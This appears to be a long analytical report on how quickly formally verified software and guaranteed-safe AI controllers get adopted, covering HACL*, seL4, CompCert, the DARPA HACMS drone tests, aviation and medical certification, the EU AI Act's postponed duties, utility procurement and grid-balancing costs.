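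The verified routine takes two 32-byte strings and returns one 32-byte string, just as the old code did, so Mozilla could swap it in without changing anything else in the browser. Firefox's automatic updates delivered the verified code to most users within weeks, without their knowing. In 2018 Google's Chrome began to use verified arithmetic from a different project for the same calculation, and the Linux kernel adopted HACL* code in 2020.

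### The drone, the helicopter and the decade after

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017, is the closest precedent for the verified firewall because its engineers tried to protect existing machines from skilled attackers. Its aircraft project cost US$18 million over four and a half years, according to Computerworld, and included Boeing, Rockwell Collins, NICTA, the software firm Galois and the University of Minnesota. The engineers first tried their methods on a small quadcopter, and Boeing's staff then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

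DARPA hired professional hackers, called the Red Team, to attack both aircraft before and after the work. According to Fisher and colleagues, the Red Team had six weeks at a time and access to all the source code and design documents. It had to attack remotely, without touching the hardware, which the engineers assumed to be correct.

The Red Team connected to the unprotected quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team broke into the unprotected helicopter within an hour through configuration and memory faults in components from outside suppliers. The attackers could have crashed it or flown it wherever they liked.

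In the first phase, the engineers replaced most of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of new code. They proved that the code makes no memory errors, which attackers commonly use to insert their own instructions. They also proved that the aircraft drops any malformed or unauthenticated message and eventually acts on every valid message it receives. After six weeks, the Red Team still hadn't broken in. The quadcopter had lost some features, though, including part of its satellite navigation.

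These 80,000 lines had much weaker guarantees than seL4. The engineers wrote much of the flight software in Ivory, a restricted programming language that rules out memory errors but doesn't ensure that a program does the right thing. They proved full correctness only for selected parts, including a geofence monitor, which overrides other commands to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area.

In the second phase, a harder test, the engineers put seL4 on the computer that communicates with the ground. The critical software ran in one partition, and an ordinary, unverified Linux system with the camera software ran in another. The engineers then gave the Red Team administrator rights inside the Linux partition, as though a break-in had already succeeded. The Red Team destroyed the camera software but couldn't get out of the partition or disturb the flight.

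In February 2017 the Little Bird flew over the hills near Mesa, Arizona, while malicious camera software and a virus on a USB stick attacked its mission computer. Some subsystems failed, but the helicopter kept flying safely, and the safety pilot on board didn't touch the controls. At the end of the project the Red Team reported no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the verified components it had assessed. Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's creators, announced that hackers at the DEF CON conference in August 2021 had also failed to break into the quadcopter.

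The results have limits. The helicopter's flight computer kept VxWorks, an unverified commercial operating system, and relied on the mission computer to shield it from outsiders. Anyone can jam a radio link, so the engineers could only specify what the aircraft should do when it loses contact. An attacker who steals an operator's credentials can give the helicopter any order. No single theorem covered the whole aircraft, so the developers linked the separate proofs by informal argument. The test was still severe, because the Red Team had every document and a foothold on board.

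Fisher and colleagues hoped that military buyers would now demand proofs, which would push contractors to learn the methods and reuse them in civilian products such as insulin pumps. In the last phase, the researchers studied possible uses in ground robots, driverless trucks, ships' control systems, weapons and satellites. Each study ended in a report, and some included a partial demonstration.

Eight years after the Arizona flight, most of the named military examples were still tests or pilot projects. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) reports successful work on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. It also says that many of the agency's tools have moved to the armed services for further development and operational use. DARPA says that two civilian organisations, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the US National Archives, use tools from its wider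 portfolio. In June 2025 the Air Force announced that it would put such tools on the MQ-9 Reaper drone, the first of several planned pilots with the services. The slides for *Provable Security* (2026), by Forrest Shull of the Pentagon, are subtitled "Developing a Strategy to Bridge the Transition Gap".

The pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew, so speed wasn't the obstacle. The work also didn't depend entirely on rare experts, since Boeing's own engineers did most of it with support from researchers. But DARPA lists a steep learning curve and unpolished tools among the drawbacks, and engineers have to repeat much of the work for every type of vehicle.

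*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the procedure. Engineers first move the existing software, unchanged, into a virtual machine on top of seL4, which doesn't yet make it safer. They then divide it into partitions with narrow channels between them, rewrite the most critical partitions, and analyse the whole. The partitions and channels depend on the aircraft. Collins Aerospace (2025) reported running its mission software for several drones, unmodified, in a virtual machine on seL4, in a simulation with real hardware in the loop. This corresponds to the first step of the procedure and came ten years after the Little Bird had flown with seL4.

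### The dates side by side

| Case | Working proof | First real use | First certified or commercial use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 2009 | 2015, test helicopter | 2024, mass-produced car (certification still planned) | No clear date |
| CompCert | By 2008 | After commercial licensing in 2014 | 2017, nuclear energy; 2026, aircraft | Not yet |
| B method, Paris metro | By 1998 | 1998, Line 14 | 1998, Line 14 | Gradual; Line 1 in 2012 |
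| HACL* | 2017 | 2017, Firefox | 2017, Firefox | Within weeks, among Firefox users |
| HACMS methods on military aircraft | 2015–2017, test flights | Reaper pilot announced in 2025 | No clear date | Not yet |

The delay from working proof to first certified or commercial use was about fifteen years for seL4, nine for CompCert, at least eight for HACMS, and less than one for Line 14 and HACL*. The average is between six and seven years, but the delays fall into two groups, one of eight years or more and one of less than a year, so a planner would do better to ask which group a new tool will belong to.

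seL4 took twenty years to get from the start of the project to the NIO car, and the proof took five of those years. Even if AI could have produced the proof instantly, the project would still have taken fifteen years.

Part of that time isn't adoption lag, however, because the lag L starts only at the readiness date R. For seL4, R is arguably 2014, when the code became open source, which makes the lag ten years instead of fifteen. For CompCert, R could be 2008 or 2014, so the lag before its nuclear use was nine years or three. The sum R + L doesn't change, but someone who hears that a toolkit will be "finished" in 2027 needs to know whether that is the readiness date. If the proofs are finished but nobody can yet buy support, adapt the tools to a different chip or find trained staff, R is still some years away. ARIA's open-source toolkit should at least avoid the five years that seL4 spent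 under a proprietary licence.

Most of the lags in the table are also too short in one respect, because they end at the first user rather than at coverage. Only HACL* clearly reached coverage for its intended job.

The table covers only five programs, all of which were adopted. Fisher and colleagues compared eight verified systems in 2017, including a file system and a web browser, and classed all but seL4 and CompCert as research prototypes. Programs that are never adopted have no adoption date, so the table omits them, which makes the typical lag look shorter than it is.

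Other features of the sample make the lag look longer. People wrote all these proofs largely by hand, before AI could help much, and a 2006 study estimated that there were fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide. Later users may have better tools and more colleagues to ask. The adopters also had no known deadline to meet, though a scare didn't necessarily speed up adoption. In 2015 two researchers took remote control of a Jeep on a highway. The manufacturer quickly recalled 1.4 million vehicles to fix the flaw, but it was another nine years before NIO's car went into mass production with seL4.

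### Interfaces, regulators and fleets

One explanation for the two groups is that verified components spread quickly when they replace existing ones without changing the interface and one organisation controls the updates, but slowly when a regulator has to approve them or they have to be installed on many separate machines.

HACL* fits this pattern, as does Infer, a tool Facebook built to check its own code. Fisher and colleagues report that Infer examines each change in under ten minutes and that programmers have to deal with its findings before their change can go in. Its guarantees are weak, mainly that certain common errors are absent, but nobody outside the company had to approve it. Even inside a company, people need persuading. An Amazon engineer who wanted his colleagues to adopt a formal method avoided that term and called it "exhaustively testable pseudo-code".

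CompCert was slow to reach use even though its interface is almost unchanged, since programmers still put in C code and get out machine code. This suggests that a convenient replacement doesn't help much while somebody else has to accept the evidence. NIO had the opposite problem. The company controlled its own software and hadn't waited for certification, but it had to build most of an operating system around the new kernel. That took some 40 people about three years, which is substantial work but a small part of seL4's fifteen years. HACMS partly solved the interface problem, because old software could run unchanged in a partition, but the vehicles in the fleet differed, and their owners and contractors still had to act one by one.

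Line 14 was an exception. Its verified software went straight into service, even though it was new and needed public safety approval. This seems to be because RATP, which bought the software, wanted the proof. Approval slowed CompCert because aircraft makers already had an accepted way to certify their software, and CompCert had to gain acceptance alongside it. On Line 14, formal proof was part of the accepted method from the beginning.

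A better explanation may therefore be that adoption is quick when the organisation that wants the proof also decides what to install. Mozilla, Facebook and RATP were in that position, but DARPA wasn't, because the armed services and their contractors decide what goes into a drone. This explanation fits all the cases, but it was based on them, so testing it properly would require a few more.

If this is right, the lag for a verified firewall will probably be closer to that of HACMS than that of HACL*. The interface need not be a problem, because the new firewall could pass the same messages over the same cables as the old one. But the researchers who want it installed don't run the pumping stations, and the water company's old firewall appears to work. An AI laboratory that decides to protect its own servers with seL4 is in a position more like NIO's. It would need a few years of engineering,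 but it wouldn't have to wait for anyone else.

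## Certification and regulation

An AI laboratory may not need permission to protect its own servers, but a company usually needs it to sell control software for aircraft, hospitals or power grids. In certification, an assessor, often a public authority, examines evidence about a product and accepts that it meets the rules. The evidence has to come from a process that the assessor and the company agreed on beforehand. This agreement lets officials who didn't build the product decide in reasonable time and treat rival manufacturers alike.

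A mathematical proof doesn't automatically fit into existing certification processes. Suppose the supplier of the island's battery controller gives the regulator a proof and a program that checks it. The regulator still needs to know whether the theorem covers the right hazards and applies to the program that will actually run, what it assumes about the battery, and whether the checker works. Without an agreed way to settle these questions, each supplier has to negotiate them from the beginning. A cautious official will probably ask for the usual tests as well, and few suppliers will want to pay for both.

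### How a proof came to count in aviation

Makers of civil aircraft software follow DO-178C, a guidance document from the American standards body RTCA, which its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. Developers classify their software by what would happen if it failed. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, Level C for failures that would significantly reduce safety margins or burden the crew, and Level E for failures with no effect on safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives at Level A, 62 at Level C, 26 at Level D and none at Level E. Most objectives concern the development process, such as tracing each piece of code to a written requirement, reviewing it, testing it and keeping records.

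One of the Level A objectives shows how a good proof could count for nothing. Suppose a fuel valve must close if two fire detectors both signal, or if the pilot pulls a handle. These three conditions have eight possible combinations. Testers don't have to try all eight, but they must show that each condition can change the outcome while the other two stay the same. Four tests are enough:

| First detector | Second detector | Handle | Valve |
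|---|---|---|---|
| signals | signals | not pulled | closes |
| silent | signals | not pulled | stays open |
| signals | silent | not pulled | stays open |
| silent | signals | pulled | closes |

A proof would cover all eight combinations, and in a larger program it would cover far more cases than anyone could test. But the objective is about tests, and a proof doesn't produce a coverage figure. Measuring coverage can also reveal problems that a proof can miss. If tests based on the requirements leave part of the program unexecuted, either a requirement is missing or the program contains code that no requirement calls for. A proof that the valve closes when it should can be valid even if the program also does something else.

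DO-333, a supplement on formal methods that RTCA published together with DO-178C, sets out what developers must show to use proofs in place of some tests. They must use a notation with a precise mathematical meaning, justify every assumption, and show that their method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false. To replace coverage testing with a proof, they must also show that the proof covers each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or leftover parts. A proof about source code also needs an argument that the compiler preserved the property. Some tests on the real computer remain compulsory.

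These conditions seem a sensible standard for a proof, since they address much the same gaps that could leave the island without power despite a valid certificate. But agreeing on them took a long time. Work on DO-178C and its supplements began in 2005, RTCA published them in December 2011, and the US Federal Aviation Administration recognised DO-178C in July 2013. The previous version, from 1992, mentioned formal methods only as an alternative that an applicant could propose.

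Airbus proposed replacing some unit tests with proofs, and did so on the A380 before DO-333 existed. So a determined company with good access to the authorities could use proofs without a standard. A standard also doesn't lead to adoption by itself. CompCert received its first certification credit for aircraft software about fourteen years after DO-333 came out.

### Machine learning in aircraft

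DO-178C works for software that people wrote. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the committee drafting a standard for machine learning, explains why DO-178C fails for neural networks. An inspector can trace a line of code to the requirement it serves, but nobody can do this for one of a network's million numerical weights, because training set them to fit the data. Measuring how much of the code the tests execute doesn't help either, because a neural network consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions, and a single test can execute nearly all of its code.

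Under the proposed alternative, which regulators call learning assurance, developers show how they chose and labelled the training data, whether it represents the conditions the aircraft will meet, and how the finished model performs on data it hasn't seen. Monzon Diaz notes in *Toward a Regulatory Framework to Certify Artificial Intelligence Applications in Aviation* that a small change in the input can produce a very different output. Developers therefore also need evidence of robustness.

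The joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, started work in June 2019. In *EUROCAE WG114*, Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai (2021) presented a plan to publish the first issue of its standard in 2022 and a second, for other kinds of AI, in 2024. By August 2025 the target for the first issue had moved to June 2026. An SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee was planning another ballot. The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, still lists the standard as a draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026. If the committee keeps to that date, the first issue will have taken seven and a half years instead of about three.

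Some of that time was unavoidable. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* explains that the committee had to find out how and why the existing standards fail before it could write a new one. It also had to satisfy more than 500 member engineers and scientists from manufacturers, airlines and authorities.

The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and developers won't be able to use it for anything above Level C. Reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error, won't be covered until the second issue. The draft also leaves out information security and human factors.

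This appears to exclude the uses where a guarantee would matter most, but the gatekeeper design may offer a way around it. Aviation rules allow developers to split a function into a Level A part and a Level C part, even where a joint failure would be catastrophic, provided the parts are sufficiently independent. The neural network could be the Level C part. The gatekeeper and the backup controller would be conventional Level A software, for which developers can already use DO-333. Monzon Diaz notes that European guidance proposes something similar for networks nobody can fully explain, with real-time monitoring and a traditional backup system for recovery.

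The world model would still be a problem. DO-178C can help an assessor decide whether the gatekeeper's code correctly implements a model of the wind, but not whether that model describes the wind well enough.

### The European regulator's timetable

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set up a task force on AI in 2018. The agency distinguishes systems that assist people (Level 1), systems that work with people as a team (Level 2) and advanced automation (Level 3). These levels describe autonomy and are unrelated to the letters in DO-178C. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) uses industry expectations to forecast the first Level 1 approvals in 2025, Level 2 and supervised Level 3 approvals around 2035, and autonomous AI after 2050. EASA stressed that 2035 was a prediction and not a formal target. It planned to complete its own policy by 2028.

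EASA is running somewhat late, but much less than the standards committee. It had planned to release its draft Level 3 guidance for consultation in 2025 but published it in June 2026. Its first proposed rules appeared in November 2025 and cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation. According to EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026), the first decisions should follow in 2027 and the last rule from the European Commission in 2028.

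Manufacturers can bring out a first product before the standard is finished, much as happened with Airbus's proofs. When a design is too novel for the existing rules, EASA can issue a special condition, an additional requirement written for that kind of design. Monzon Diaz describes one for machine learning that refers applicants to the Level 1 guidance, and by 2023 EASA was already using its guidance this way in certification projects. Applicants who take this route have to work out more of the details with the authority.

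In the roadmap, EASA also says it is investigating formal methods to verify AI models and perhaps to make up for the missing coverage analysis, but warns that they may not scale to large models. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes a principle that could help guaranteed-safe tools more directly. Under this principle, an AI tool may not need official qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

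An AI that searches for proofs could benefit from this principle, since a small checker examines every proof it finds. Developers then wouldn't have to qualify each new version of the AI, which would matter a great deal if they replaced it every few months.

### Medical devices and updates approved in advance

American regulators have approved AI in medicine much faster. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting the time the maker takes to answer questions, so the whole procedure commonly takes four to six months.

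A guaranteed-safe controller could take longer than half a year to certify. The months of review don't include the time the maker spends developing the device and collecting evidence. Equivalence to an older device is also a much weaker claim than a bound on the probability of harm. The first verified controller of its kind would probably have no older device to be compared with, so it would need one of the FDA's longer procedures.

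The FDA's rules for updating medical devices are the more useful precedent. A maker who significantly changes a cleared device normally has to submit it again, which is awkward for software that developers could retrain every month. The FDA now accepts a predetermined change control plan as part of the original application. In the plan, the maker describes its intended changes, how it will develop and test each one, and how they could affect patients. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release the updates it covers without a new review.

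For example, the maker of a program that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and promise to release only versions that find at least 95 percent of the cases in a fixed test set. The maker can send a version that meets this threshold to hospitals at once, but not one that also diagnoses tumours, because the FDA never reviewed that use.

Guaranteed-safe AI seems unusually well suited to such plans. The approved test could be formal: any new main controller is acceptable if it works behind the same gatekeeper, with the same world model and specification. The assessor would examine those three things once, and the company could then replace the neural network as often as it liked. But the plan would no longer apply if the company changed the battery or moved the system to another island, because that would change the world model.

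The FDA took more than five years to make it routine to authorize planned changes to AI medical devices in advance. It proposed the idea in a discussion paper in April 2019, Congress gave it explicit legal authority in December 2022, and it issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

### The postponed duty in the EU AI Act

Aviation and medicine had regulators long before AI. In many other fields, the EU AI Act creates the first general legal duty to show that an AI system is safe. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the safety of critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already needed safety approval, such as lifts and medical devices.

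The EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to manage risks, document their work, control their data, provide for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It doesn't specify what level of accuracy is appropriate. European technical standards are supposed to make such requirements concrete, and a supplier that follows the official standards is legally presumed to have complied. Without them, a supplier has to make its own case that it complies, as an aircraft maker that relied on a proof had to do before DO-333.

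In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The work involves many interests, and the responsible committee has a task group on inclusiveness. In December 2025, ETUC was still trying to widen participation in the drafting through its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which that group reviews. Wider participation probably makes the standards fairer but is unlikely to speed up the drafting.

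EU legislators then postponed the duties. The European Parliament passed its resolution on the amending law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), on 16 June. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first set of duties would have applied. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, a delay of sixteen months, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a delay of twelve months.

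Suppose a proof of safety for a controller costs €2 million and would prevent expected losses of €5 million, of which the supplier would bear €500,000 and customers and the public the rest. The supplier won't pay for the proof voluntarily, even though society would gain €3 million from it. If the law bars the controller from the market until someone shows that it is safe, the supplier has a reason to pay, provided it expects to earn enough from sales. Until such a law is in force, fewer firms have that reason.

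The delay could also have lasting effects. Under the original Act, high-risk systems already on the market when the duties began were mostly exempt until their makers significantly changed the design. If that cut-off has moved with the duties, suppliers have sixteen more months to install systems that may never need the evidence. Firms that prepared for August 2026 have learned that they could have waited, and may be slower to spend money before the next deadline.

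However, the loss for guaranteed-safe tools is probably smaller than this suggests. The Act requires evidence of safety, not proofs. For most of the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, suppliers assess their own compliance. If a supplier can satisfy the law with €1 million of testing and paperwork, it won't spend €2 million on a proof. Aviation is different because Level A testing is so demanding that a proof can be cheaper than the tests it replaces.

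The new timetable might even help the tools a little, because ARIA's programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, within weeks of the first new date. If the duties had applied from August 2026, suppliers would have met them with conventional methods before the toolkit was ready. By 2028 those methods would have been accepted, and a supplier who offered a proof would have had to persuade assessors who were already satisfied with them.

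### Does regulation delay safe tools or create the demand for them?

The complaint that regulation delays safe technology is partly justified. An assessor can keep a new, safer product waiting while the older equipment it would replace stays in use. EASA says learning during operation is incompatible with current certification, so makers can't rely on safety-related systems that keep adapting, however well those systems are monitored. A company that submits a proof may also wait longer than one that submits familiar tests, because assessors are less used to evaluating proofs.

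But this complaint assumes that somebody would buy the safer product if the regulator did not obstruct it. The record of verified software offers only limited support for that assumption. NIO didn't wait for certification, but RATP needed safety approval to open Line 14, and the armed services, which had no comparable obligation, were slow to adopt the HACMS methods.

According to EASA's roadmap, aviation's high safety standards had pushed some applicants away from machine learning and back towards AI based on explicit logic and knowledge, and EASA widened its plans partly for this reason. These companies switched because they expected to have to justify their technology, not because anyone had told them which to choose. Without the rules, they would have had little reason to give up machine learning, which was more fashionable.

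Regulation also slows the competition. An airline can't install an opaque neural network in the cockpit while it waits for a certified controller, so the certified controller doesn't lose its market during approval. For AI controllers in regulated industries, then, the demand that regulation creates seems to me more important than the delay, which is tolerable. Without regulation, a certified controller would come to market sooner, but it would have to compete with cheaper systems that offer no guarantee.

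The balance is different for defences. Attackers don't wait for approval, so the pumping stations stay exposed while an assessor examines a verified firewall. The AI Act doesn't compensate for this by creating demand, because a conventional verified firewall isn't an AI system. Even for AI products, the Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure. Unless another rule requires water companies to improve their defences, certification adds expense and delay for the firewall's supplier without bringing it customers.

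### Writing the standard and certifying the product

The time a committee needs to write a standard is separate from the time an assessor needs to certify one product under it, though people often add the two together. The table shows how long writing the standards has taken.

| Rules | Work began | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-333 | 2005 | Published in 2011, DO-178C recognised in the US in 2013 |
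| ARP6983 / ED-324, first issue | 2019 | Draft, publication planned for December 2026 |
| EASA's rules for AI | 2018 | First proposal published, first decisions planned for 2027 |
| FDA change plans for AI devices | 2019 | Final guidance since December 2024 |

Suppose a standard takes w years to write and a product takes c years to certify under it. If the committee starts h years before the tools are ready, the first product is certified max(0, w − h) + c years after they are ready. Later products need only c years. With illustrative values of w = 7 and c = 2, the first product takes nine years if the committee starts when the tools are ready and four years if it starts five years earlier. The second product takes two years in either case, so a planner who treats the first product's nine years as typical will greatly overestimate the lag for the rest.

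The head start has limits, because a committee can't settle the details of tools it has never seen. The work of writing a standard also has to be repeated if the technology changes. The first issue of ARP6983 won't cover reinforcement learning, and EASA's conference in September 2026 included research on large language models, which raise further questions. If a new kind of AI arrives every three years and a standard takes seven years to write, each standard will describe an older kind of AI by the time it is published.

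A standard for gatekeepers would cover world models, specifications, verifiers and backup controllers, so the assessor wouldn't need to consider what kind of network proposes the actions. A standards committee would still have to revise it as verification methods changed, but not every time someone invented a new way to train a network.

The time per product depends on what counts as one product. A verified firewall could be the same at every pumping station, so a single certificate might cover thousands of installations, with a local check that each one is set up correctly. For battery controllers, somebody has to approve a separate world model for each island. People who understand both the proofs and the power grid well enough to do this may be hard to find. EASA has already warned that its staff could fall behind industry in their knowledge of AI. If an authority can assess ten islands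 a year and a hundred apply at once, the last of them waits ten years, longer than the committee needed to write the standard.

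## Procurement and installation in infrastructure

After certification, the water company still has to fund its firewall, test it, connect it to equipment of many ages and train staff to run it.

### From approval to the last pumping station

The first step is usually to secure funding. Water and power networks are monopolies, so a regulator decides in advance how much they may charge customers over a fixed period, and the companies plan their spending to match. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances supply and demand on Britain's electricity grid, says its current regulatory period runs from April 2026 to March 2028. National Grid, which owns the transmission lines in England and Wales, gave investors a five-year financial framework as it moved to a new price control in 2026.

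If a product is equally likely to be certified at any point in such a period, and the company can buy it only in the next one, the average wait is half a period, which is one year at NESO and two and a half years under a five-year plan. A company could avoid the wait by including the firewall in its plan before certification, but it would then be asking customers to pay for something that might never be approved.

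The tender and the pilot come next. Public buyers generally have to invite competing offers, which is awkward when only one firm makes the product. The pilot has to last long enough to include the conditions that matter. If the trial on the island ended in September, the engineers wouldn't know how the standby generator behaves in cold weather, so a year is about the minimum.

Old equipment probably causes the least predictable delays. Pump controllers may use message formats that the firewall's developers have never seen, and a firewall that blocks one legitimate command can cut off the water supply. Engineers have to wait for planned maintenance to install the firewall, because they can't switch off a working station at any time. Operators on every shift also need to know what to do when the firewall rejects a message.

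Suppose the company has 300 pumping stations and its crews can equip two a week. Installation takes 150 weeks, or nearly three years. If the company first waits two and a half years for the money and spends a year each on the tender and the pilot, it finishes about seven and a half years after certification.

Now suppose the company fits firewalls only when it is replacing the old control equipment anyway. If that equipment lasts 15 years and its ages are evenly spread, the company replaces it at one fifteenth of the stations each year, and 90 percent of them have firewalls after 13.5 years. The total is then 18 years. Apart from the five-year plan, these numbers are invented, and real ones will vary a lot between companies. But if they are roughly right, whether a company is willing to disturb working equipment before the end of its life matters more than the budget cycle, tender and pilot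 combined.

Long equipment life also hurts latecomers. If a company buys an ordinary AI controller in 2028 and expects it to last 15 years, the maker of a certified controller may have to wait until 2043 to sell to that company.

Software in a central control room is much easier to install. In December 2023 NESO launched the first stage of its Open Balancing Platform, which lets its staff send instructions to many small units at once. Nobody had to visit the batteries to install it. According to NESO's *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report* (2026), the volume of battery actions in its balancing market was more than fifteen times as high in March 2026 as in April 2023. Some of that growth must come from new batteries, though, and reaching that level still took more than two years after the launch.

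Another control-room upgrade will let NESO use dynamic line rating, which adjusts how much power a line may carry according to the weather. EnergyMarketPrice (2026) reports that NESO will complete the work in phases by 2027–28, and that it could save consumers up to £400 million in 2030. So even a single buyer with one control room and a good financial reason to hurry needs a couple of years to complete an upgrade.

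### What better grid balancing would be worth

Dalrymple has often used the power grid as an example of what a certified AI controller could do. NESO's *Balancing costs* explains that the operator pays power stations, batteries and other providers to keep supply equal to demand and the flow on each line within its limit. Dalrymple told the Future of Life Institute that this costs about £3 billion a year, up from about half a billion ten years earlier. He thought that AI could reduce the cost by moving stored energy at the right times, but that operators reasonably don't trust today's AI systems with such decisions.

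His first figure is right. NESO's balancing costs were £3,093 million in the year to March 2026. His figure for ten years earlier is too low. National Grid, which then ran the system, spent £989 million in 2014–15 and slightly more the year before, according to Utility Week's *Balancing costs could double to £2bn within five years*. Costs have roughly tripled, which is still a strong reason to look for a better method.

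It's less clear how much of the £3 billion a better controller could save. In March 2026, the most expensive month of that year, NESO spent £373 million, of which £287.5 million went on thermal constraints. These arise mainly when Scottish wind farms could produce more power than the lines to the south can carry. NESO then pays wind farms to produce less and generators beyond the bottleneck to produce more. It cut wind output by 1,473 gigawatt-hours that month. A very large battery that stores one gigawatt-hour and fills once a day could have absorbed 31 gigawatt-hours of this, or about 2 percent.

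No controller can push more power through a line that is already full, so the main remedy is to build more lines. Enerdata's *UK must commit GBP89bn to modernize its power network, NESO reports* puts the cost at roughly £89 billion through the 2030s. pv magazine's *Grid balancing costs up 10% in Great Britain* reports that annual balancing costs may reach £8 billion in 2030 and that faster building could save billions.

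Dalrymple hoped that each application his programme demonstrated would be worth about £1 billion a year. NESO spent about £85 million on everything except thermal constraints in March 2026, or roughly £1 billion a year at that rate. A controller that reduced only those costs would have to eliminate almost all of them to reach his target.

Software for planning maintenance outages could be worth more than faster control of batteries, and it would be easier to introduce. NESO estimates that arranging outages better saved about £329 million in March alone, though this deserves some caution because it relies on the operator's own estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Engineers can check an outage plan days before it takes effect, but they can't check a second-by-second controller's actions in advance.

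A certified controller would need a world model that allows for forecast errors. NESO's day-ahead forecasts of demand missed by an average of 985 megawatts in March 2026, compared with 793 in the same month over the previous five years, and errors in solar forecasts were the largest cause. The wider the range of errors the model allows for, the more power the controller has to hold in reserve and the less money it saves.

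NESO also has little safety to gain from an AI controller. In March the grid's frequency was never more than 0.3 hertz from its target for longer than a minute. An operator with that record would buy a controller to save money, and would need very good evidence that it was safe before using it. A proof could be part of that evidence, but NESO would probably still want to run the controller alongside its existing methods for a year or more.

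Dalrymple expected a demonstration in a few fields around 2028. ARIA still lists grid balancing among the possible fields, although it has cancelled the later phase of applications to physical systems. HASH's supply-chain team used its interviews in the drug industry to identify the most promising uses of guaranteed-safe AI. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test products that it hopes will cut costs and deliver more drugs on time. These ordinary commercial aims suggest that the guarantee would make a drug company willing to let an AI make decisions, but that the company would pay for the AI because it lowers costs.

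### How long armed forces wait for a first capability

Talking to users early can prevent expensive mistakes. For example, the developers of OCX, the US Space Force's ground system for controlling GPS satellites, didn't take enough account of users' feedback, and by 2019 they had a growing list of unresolved problems. In late 2025, after more than 13 years and $7 billion, the Air Force's head of acquisition recommended cancelling OCX.

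The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, tracks OCX and 103 other costly weapon programmes. It measures the time from the start of a programme to initial operational capability, when at least some units have a usable version of the system and can operate and maintain it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts the average for major programmes at just over 12 years. The 43 that have reached initial capability took 11 years on average, and 17 others expect to need more than 12. The overall average leaves out six programmes that have yet to set a new date after long delays, so GAO expects it to rise.

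These figures overstate the adoption lag because they run from the start of a programme, often long before the technology works. Much of the 11 years would therefore fall before a guaranteed-safe tool is ready. The figures also understate the lag because they end when the first units can use the system, which may be years before the whole force has it.

The F-15EX, a new version of an old fighter aircraft, is a better comparison for a finished AI tool. Its critical technologies were already mature when it entered the Pentagon's fast track for buying equipment, which is supposed to take five years, and it reached full-rate production within that time. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered the track between 2018 and 2025 had immature technologies, and many of those 18 struggled to produce anything soldiers could use in that time. GAO wants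 immature technologies developed separately before a programme enters the track.

As with seL4, a buyer who starts before a tool is ready may spend years finishing someone else's research. The F-15EX took several years even though the technology was mature and the owner had an enormous budget and could order its staff to use the result.

### Replacing the world's encryption

The closest parallel to installing guaranteed-safe tools before a deadline is replacing encryption that quantum computers could break. Most secure connections rely on calculations that ordinary computers can't reverse in any useful time, but a large enough quantum computer could. This threat is well understood, and only its date is uncertain. *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (House Republican Policy Committee, 2026) describes post-quantum cryptography as a new generation of encryption designed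 to resist quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first standards for it in 2024.

Encryption does two jobs, and the methods used for them need replacing on different schedules. The first is key establishment, in which two computers agree on a secret key for their conversation. Replacing it is more urgent because attackers can store data now and decrypt it once they have a quantum computer, a risk that Mosca's inequality accounts for. The second is digital signatures, which show who sent a message or wrote a program. These can usually wait a little longer, because an attacker must already have a quantum computer to forge one.

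Signatures matter more for a pumping station, however. EFF's *Yikes, Encryption's Y2K Moment is Coming Years Early* (2026) warns that someone with a quantum computer could more easily insert malicious software into systems that nobody has updated. A pump controller with a 15-year life installed in 2027 would be in use until 2042. If it can check only the old kind of signature, an attacker could eventually install a forged update on it.

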